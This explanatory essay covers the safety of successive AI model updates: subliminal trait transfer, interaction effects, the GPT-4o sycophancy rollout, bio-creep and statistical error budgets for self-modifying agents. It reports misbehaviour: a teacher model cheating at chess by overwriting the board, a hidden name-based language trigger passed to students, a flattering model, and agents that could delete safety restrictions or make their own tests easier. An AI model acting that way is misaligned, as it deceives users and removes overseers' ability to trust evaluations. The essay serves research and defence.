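Training on these numbers also had side effects. The Qwen model normally refused to name a favourite politician 20–25% of the time, and it refused less often after training on numbers from the teachers with political preferences. However, the results varied a lot. For some animals, training on numbers from a teacher that preferred the animal made the student choose it less often, and a Ministral model with 8 billion weights showed almost no effect for any trait.

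More serious traits can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that always tried to cheat in a chess game it could not win honestly, for example by overwriting the positions on the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the controls. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. In both experiments, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. But training on only the text of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting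 letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

Researchers disagree about how far the effect depends on training details. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Later work has weakened the conclusion that LoRA is responsible. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Feng in which the pattern across ranks disappeared with well-chosen training settings and enough data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning passed on preferences with one standard method of adjusting the weights, but not with another, AdamW. AdamW worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text at least as much, so here too the amount of change was a poor guide to its effect.

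The prompt can matter as much as the training method. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the conversation began with the standard instructions used in training, but in 13% when it began without instructions.

Subliminal learning mainly requires that the teacher and student come from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. A developer that uses one version of a model to write training data for the next version meets this condition. A teacher can also pass on a preference by scoring what the student writes. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi had a student model write made-up words or numbers, while a judge model with a hidden preference for an animal scored each attempt. The preference reached the student through the scores alone in 17 of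 48 set-ups. The effects were small, on the order of a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names.

One possible defence is a KL penalty that keeps the student close to its starting point early in training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this greatly reduced the transfer of traits while preserving much of what the student was meant to learn. The study also found that numbers generated by a teacher with no special preference could shift the student's preferences, so comparing the student only with the untrained model would exaggerate the teacher's influence.

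Only tests of the trained model measure what an update did. A list of new datasets shows what went into the update, and the amount of compute or the change in the weights gives some idea of its size. Both can give reviewers useful grounds for suspicion, but a search for dangerous content would find nothing in the number sequences, and a size limit would favour the rank-1 adapter over full fine-tuning.

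### How to measure an interaction

An interaction effect is the part of a combined change's effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs at rate r₀ in the baseline, r_A with change A, r_B with change B and r_AB with both. Then

interaction = (r_AB − r₀) − (r_A − r₀) − (r_B − r₀) = r_AB − r_A − r_B + r₀

Interactions are likely when two safeguards back each other up. In this invented example, a model refuses most dangerous requests, and a separate filter blocks most of the harmful answers that it does give. Change A makes the model more willing to answer, and change B makes the filter faster but less accurate:

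| Version | Dangerous requests the model answers | Harmful answers the filter misses | Requests that end in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| A only | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| B only | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| A and B | 30% | 30% | 9% |

Each change alone adds two percentage points, so a reviewer who added the effects would expect a rate of 5% with both. The true rate is 9%, and the interaction is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4 points. If the limit is 6%, each change passes alone but the combination fails.

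The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Each change in the example triples the rate, so multiplying the effects would have correctly predicted 9%. Changes can also be unacceptable together even without an interaction. If the limit were 4%, the 5% expected from adding the effects would already be too high.

Drake and Eberstadt's experiments contain a real case. The table below shows the share of misaligned answers from the 32-billion-weight chat model, averaged over four training runs for each combination:

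| Training data | Full fine-tuning | Rank-32 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Insecure code | 0.34% | 3.41% |

Compared with full fine-tuning on secure code, switching only the data to insecure code or only the method to an adapter barely changes the rate. Making both changes raises it to 3.41%, an interaction of 3.15 points. A developer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

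Combining separately developed parts carries a similar risk, since Nadaf found that spreading bad data over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than you would expect from merging separately trained changes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example from a commercial product is the update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it a year earlier. For each update, the company typically tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that model for release.

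The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. Memory also seemed to increase sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

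Changes to rewards can interact even when their scores simply add up. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer three points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer two points above the frank one. Adding either new signal alone leaves the frank answer one point ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer one point ahead, so training starts to favour it.

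The combined model went through the usual review before release. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related issues, such as emotional reliance on the model, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

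OpenAI weighed good test results against the unease of a few testers and decided to launch. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

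OpenAI tested the changes separately and then together, so the failure came from the lack of a sycophancy test as well as from an interaction. Without that test, the company could have missed the problem even if a single change had caused it. It is unclear how much of the problem was an interaction in the strict sense, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no sycophancy rates for the separate changes. Perhaps each change made the model slightly more sycophantic, and the increases simply added up.

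OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative. The last of these changes could delay good updates, but it is hard to judge how many, because OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

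### Testing combinations

The minimum remedy is to test the exact combination of changes that users will receive. This takes only one round of testing and can detect any kind of interaction, as long as the tests measure the behaviour it affects. But it does not show which change caused a problem. If the developer then removes or adjusts a change, the new combination needs its own test.

To find the cause, a developer can train versions of the model that each leave out one change. In the invented example with the filter, leaving out change A lowers the rate from 9% to 3%. A therefore adds six percentage points when B is present, but only two when added to the baseline. This method fails if two changes each cause the same fault independently, because the fault remains when either one is left out, so neither appears to be the cause.

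A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination. Ten changes that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. The table compares the cost of each approach for ten changes:

| What the developer tests | Versions, including the baseline |
|---|---|
| The final combination | 2 |
| The final combination, and versions that each leave out one change | 12 |
| Each change alone and each pair | 56 |
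| Every combination | 1,024 |

A fractional factorial design uses a carefully chosen subset of the possible versions. With 32 of the 1,024 versions, a developer can separate the average effect of each change from interactions between pairs of changes, but can't tell some of those interactions apart from each other. Interactions among three or more changes can still distort the results, so the developer usually has to assume they are small.

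For large models, training is the main expense, and one run per version may not be enough. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's four runs with the adapter, insecure code led to no more misaligned answers than secure code did (0.12% in both cases). Training each of 32 versions three times would take 96 runs. Experiments with smaller models are cheaper, but they would not have shown this effect, which appeared only in the largest of the three Qwen models.

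Developers can save money by testing every combination only of changes that could plausibly affect the same behaviour. The three changes that OpenAI named in the April update would give only eight combinations. Testing all combinations of filters, tools and standing instructions costs even less, because developers can switch these on and off without retraining and need only run more evaluations.

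## How small losses add up over many updates

Testing the exact combination of changes that users will receive can determine whether one update is acceptable. But each approved version usually becomes the baseline for the next, so a developer who releases twenty updates relies on a chain of twenty comparisons. The fifth premise of the differential argument, that tolerated losses have not used up the safety margin, applies to the whole chain.

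If version B is at least as good as version A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. This reasoning fails if each version is allowed to be up to 2 points worse than the one before, because C could then be 4 points worse than A. Developers can rarely avoid allowing some loss, since no finite sample can prove that two versions perform exactly equally well. The largest loss that a test allows while still calling a new version no worse is the test's non-inferiority margin.

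### Real losses and test errors

Suppose the margin is 1 point and every update lowers the model's true score by half a point. A perfect test would correctly approve every update because each loss is within the margin, and after twenty updates the model would be 10 points worse.

Test errors add up even if the rule is sound. If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unacceptable update, and errors are independent, then a developer who proposes twenty updates, all unacceptable, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of getting at least one approved. If only four of the twenty are unacceptable, the chance is 19%. The risk therefore depends partly on how many unacceptable updates the developer proposes, which nobody knows in advance.

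A larger test set reduces testing errors but doesn't stop losses within the margin from adding up. Comparing every version with a fixed early one limits the total loss, but each new test can still give a wrong result. A certified region of weights avoids both problems, but so far this has worked only for small networks or small parts of large ones.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

In drug trials, "bio-creep" means a gradual decline through a series of "no worse" judgements. Researchers run a non-inferiority trial to show that a new drug is at most slightly less effective than an existing one. Doctors may accept a small loss in return for fewer side effects or easier use. But if drug B passes a trial against A and becomes the standard for testing C, and C then becomes the standard for testing D, D may be clearly worse than A even though every trial succeeded.

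Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, note that D'Agostino and colleagues raised this concern in 2003. Gladstone and Vach examined the margins in 174 trials, mostly of drugs. For each trial, they simulated 10,000 similar ones and calculated how often a treatment that passed was worse than the standard. The median across the 174 trials was 56%, assuming that 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse. Passing was therefore only weak evidence that a treatment was as good as the standard. However, "worse" includes differences too small to matter to a patient, and the result depends heavily on the assumed 69%.

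*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated whole chains of trials and found that bio-creep was rare unless the older drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. For example, an antibiotic might lose its effect as bacteria become resistant, and showing that a new drug is "no worse" would then mean much less. A baseline AI model can weaken in a similar way as attackers find new jailbreaks.

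Poor measurement also makes an inferior drug more likely to pass. Suppose the old drug cures 80% of patients and the new one 70%, but a tenth of the patients in each group take the other group's drug. The measured cure rates are then 79% and 71%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, switching on this scale can raise the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Anything that makes two AI models look more alike has the same effect, such as a judge that misses subtle harm or models that behave well when they recognise the test. These faults would make it harder to pass a test that requires proof of improvement.

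The medical remedies keep part of the comparison fixed. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends using the same high-quality comparison drug throughout a network of trials. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin partly on the original trials that compared the older drug with a placebo.

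### Choosing the version to compare with

Software is easier to change than a drug, so it can go through many updates quickly. In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) simulated manufacturers releasing updates under an automatic approval rule. Their programs classify patients, and the rule is based on sensitivity (the share of ill patients the program detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update is acceptable relative to an earlier version if it loses no more than 5 percentage points on either measure and improves at least one.

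In one simulation, each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the two measures take turns. The table shows the true values if the first version scores 90% on both:

| Updates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable relative to the last version? | Acceptable relative to the first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% | yes | yes |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% | yes | no |
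| 3 | 86.25% | 90% | yes | no |
| 4 | 87.5% | 87.5% | yes | no |
| 20 | 77.5% | 77.5% | yes | no |

Every pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty updates lower both by 12.5 points. The second update is already worse than the first version on both measures. When Feng and colleagues simulated a policy of comparing each update only with the last approved version, bio-creep occurred consistently.

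Comparing each update with the first version did worst in another simulation, where the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The policy behaved much like one that approves everything, because a program that has improved a lot can lose most of its gains and still be acceptable relative to the first version. If the first version scored 80% and the current one scores 92%, a replacement that scores 81% would pass. Comparing each update with the last version gave the best average performance.

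Feng and colleagues' own policies require an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. An update that scored 81% would then fail against the version that scored 92%. If the tests made no errors, no measure could fall more than 5 points below the best value reached by any approved version. These policies controlled bio-creep in the first simulation and avoided the large swings in the second.

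They also limit test errors. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of fifteen rounds could not exceed 0.2, and a manufacturer regained its allowance as old tests left the window. One of the two policies grants more allowance when a new version proves clearly superior. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward approval alone, because a manufacturer could gain approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

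The extra protection slows progress. When every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, the policy with rewards produced a final version that was on average 4 points behind the one produced by comparing each proposal with the last version. The policies also performed poorly when the ranking of the versions kept changing, because a bad update could look better when it was tested. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and an automatic policy could handle the updates in between.

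### Agents that keep whatever scores higher

AI agents that modify themselves can run hundreds of tests, so errors add up quickly. Such an agent proposes a change to its own instructions, tools or code, tries it on a small set of questions, and usually keeps it if the score rises. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes whichever ones succeed.

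In the experiments, small Qwen models revised their own instructions and checked every revision on the same 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, they still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes did not help on fresh questions, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 percentage points.

PACE replaces the simple rule with a betting test. Both versions answer the same questions, and the test ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. An imaginary stake starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the new version is right, and shrinks by half whenever only the old one is. If the new version is no better, the bet is fair at best, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer mixed sequence.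 The agent can check the stake after every question without raising the risk of error.

With this test, the agents adopted almost no changes when no improvement was available. ZayxShawn also planted a harmful instruction that an agent could improve by removing, and PACE accepted only that change in all five runs with each of two models. But the 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, so over twenty worthless proposals, the chance of accepting at least one could still reach 64%.

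### An error budget for the whole sequence

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a paper they revised in September 2026, set one limit for the entire sequence. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the change is useful. Such a proof is hard to obtain for a trained network, so Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead. Their procedure has five steps:

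1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, together with the current version, the score and the method of testing.
3. Before seeing any results, it reserves an error allowance αₖ for this test, the k-th so far.
4. Both versions take the same freshly drawn test items. The candidate replaces the current version only if the evidence is strong enough for αₖ. In a betting test, the stake has to reach 1/αₖ.
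5. The system records the allowance as spent, even if the candidate failed or something interrupted the test.

The allowances must add up to no more than a total budget δ, for example 5%. One suitable schedule gives the kth test an allowance of αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the intermediate terms cancel and the sum stays below δ for any number of tests.

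The theorem states that the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. The proof is short. Let Bₖ be the event that the k-th candidate is not an improvement and passes anyway. The test guarantees that Bₖ has a probability of at most αₖ, whatever happened earlier. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

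Pr(B₁ or B₂ or …) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ

The events don't have to be independent, and earlier results may influence later proposals. Privacy losses add up in a similar way under basic composition.

The procedure also prevents real losses from adding up, because it requires every accepted change to be an improvement, with no margin for small losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score never falls, provided that its definition and the source of test items stay the same throughout. Because the score is an average, an update could raise it and still make a rare catastrophe more likely. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not limit such losses.

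### What the budget costs

Wu and colleagues first tried the procedure on a problem with known answers. The system had to choose how finely a numerical method should divide an interval when it estimates 36 integrals. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each rule:

| Rule | Runs with a false approval | Final success rate | Average comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what looks better after brief screening | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
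| Confirm each change with a separate 5% limit | none observed | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm each change within a shared 5% budget | none observed | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Here, confirming changes on fresh data provided the benefit, while sharing the budget had only drawbacks. With a stricter definition of success, even screening alone produced no false approvals and reached the same final result as both kinds of confirmation.

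Simulations with random updates did show a difference, with false approvals in 0.15–0.20% of runs under the shared budget and 3.35–3.95% under separate limits. But nearly all the errors the shared budget avoided were approvals of changes with no effect, so it prevented very little harm. It also accepted fewer useful updates than separate limits did, averaging 5.03 per run compared with 5.36 in one setting, and 0.32 compared with 1.30 when the largest available improvements were smaller.

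Wu and colleagues also used the procedure while training an image classifier. It accepted the first candidate, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65% to 77%. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but it was no better on 25,000 confirmation draws, so the procedure rejected it. A separate 5% limit would have led to the same decisions.

Approvals become harder because each new test receives a smaller allowance. Under the schedule above, the tenth test may spend only 0.05/110, or about 0.045%. In PACE's form of the betting test, the stake would have to reach 2,200 instead of 20, which takes at least 19 wins in a row instead of eight. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their own test would detect an average gain of 0.10, on a scale where each item counts as +1 or −1, using at most 512 items:

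| Error allowance | Chance that their test approves the gain | Highest possible chance for any test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Tenth test in the shared budget | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth test in the shared budget | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but even the best possible one would rarely approve this gain at the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues prove that if this kind of evidence has a fixed cap, the system will approve only a finite number of changes, however long it runs.

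A developer who can collect more test items is better off. According to a formula in the paper, a simpler test with a fixed sample size needs about 1,800 items to detect the same gain 80% of the time with an allowance of 5%, and about 3,270 at the tenth test's allowance. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many items in either case. Over a long series of updates, shrinking gains can therefore increase the number of items needed more than the shrinking allowance does.

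Scores from earlier rounds can reduce the amount of testing. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare several candidates with the same current version, which has to attempt each task only once. They also use past scores to predict new ones, so the test only has to examine the prediction errors. In six recorded runs of a Qwen model rewriting its own instructions, this method decided every round correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores. The rounds can share one error budget, but the guarantee doesn't extend to tasks outside the fixed set.

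### When an error budget still permits decline

Wang and colleagues' method lets a developer tolerate a loss on control tasks, measured against the current version. Each accepted candidate becomes the current version for the next round, so performance on those tasks could decline over a chain of updates even if every test decision is correct. An error budget doesn't prevent this because it limits only wrong decisions, and accepting a tolerated loss isn't one.

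The same is true of the system that Sengupta (2026) describes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*. It keeps the underlying language model fixed and lets an agent modify the instructions and software around it. A change passes if the corrected lower confidence limit for its benefit is no worse than a small tolerated loss. The tests share a fixed error budget, but twenty changes could each cause the full tolerated loss.

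Sengupta also points out that an agent of this kind influences its own data, how others judge it and the options it considers. Most of the theorems behind such systems assume that these are independent of the agent. If that assumption fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Sengupta says the combined system has not been proved safe. He left the test for software changes out of the live programming experiments because it took too long, so the system's gains on those tasks are not evidence that the test works.

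Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, avoid accumulated losses by requiring a net gain from every update. Suppose an agent fails at 20% of its tasks, and an update may change its average performance on the other 80% by up to 5 points. That could lower its overall performance by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. The update must therefore add more than 4 points overall through the tasks the agent used to fail, plus an allowance for measurement error. If it adds 6 points before that allowance, the net gain is at least 2. The guaranteed gains add up when the error probabilities of all the steps stay within a total budget. After three updates with guaranteed gains of 2, 1 and 1 points, the agent is at least 4 points better than at the start, unless one of the errors covered by the budget occurs.

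The requirement becomes difficult to meet as an agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains are small. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case, halving the remaining gap at least doubles the minimum amount of testing needed to validate an improvement. Good updates can also fail much earlier for lack of evidence. In an experiment with data science problems, Cai and colleagues used three methods to generate 288 modifications, and repeated tests suggested that 26% to 39% of each method's modifications met the target. The validation rule, which had only 48 tasks in each setting, approved two. Further runs confirmed that one of the rejected modifications would have improved the agent's success rate on the test tasks by at least 5.6 points.

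### Models that help build or judge their successors

Under Wu and colleagues' theorem, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ, even if a hostile model proposes the changes. But the theorem assumes that an update cannot alter the scoring, the access to test data, the software that runs the test or the record of the budget. Any change to these needs its own justification.

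A small change to the budget record could undo the guarantee. If a fault reset the count after every test, each candidate would receive the first test's allowance of 2.5%. After twenty worthless candidates, the chance of at least one false approval could reach 40% instead of 5%, even though each test on its own would look valid.

Developers of self-modifying agents have taken similar precautions. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may delete safety restrictions from the software around it, or find the answers without doing the task. The researchers therefore put all their safeguards in parts that the agent cannot modify, and recommend that people review the new code before using it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows changes to the evaluator, but only when its results differ from those of a separate, real-world evaluator.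 Without this kind of outside reference, an agent could raise its score by making the test easier.

A model can also weaken an evaluation by serving as the judge. Suppose that over several generations, the true rate of harmful answers rises from 5% to 10%, while the share that each new judge detects falls from 80% to 40%. The recorded rate stays at 4% throughout. If the latest judge regraded the first model's answers, it would find harm in 2% of them, compared with 4% of the new ones, which would reveal the increase. Both figures would still be far too low, so the developer also needs a judge that does not descend from the models it grades. In Kim and Choi's experiments with hidden preferences, a judge sometimes passed on its own preference through scores alone, which is another reason to use a separate judge.

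These problems are becoming practical. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it also depends on models judging work by their own family. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) took a second figure, Claude's share of code contributions, from the company's securities filing. Neither figure measures how much of this work went into the tests and monitoring for the next Claude model. If Claude helps write that software, the developer has to show that the evaluator is still independent, for example through human review or tests that outsiders control.

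Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation he outlined in November would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The wait would give the testers and evaluators time to find a defect before the model could affect its successor's code, training data or tests. SecureBio's check of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days, so 60 days would leave time for a longer investigation or a second round of tests.

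The delay would help only if evaluators used it for a full check, and its effect on a long chain of updates would depend on what counts as "much stronger". Regulators would need to compare each model with the last one that completed the wait, or a series of modest improvements might never trigger the delay. Anthropic's former fourfold threshold similarly used the last fully assessed model as its baseline.
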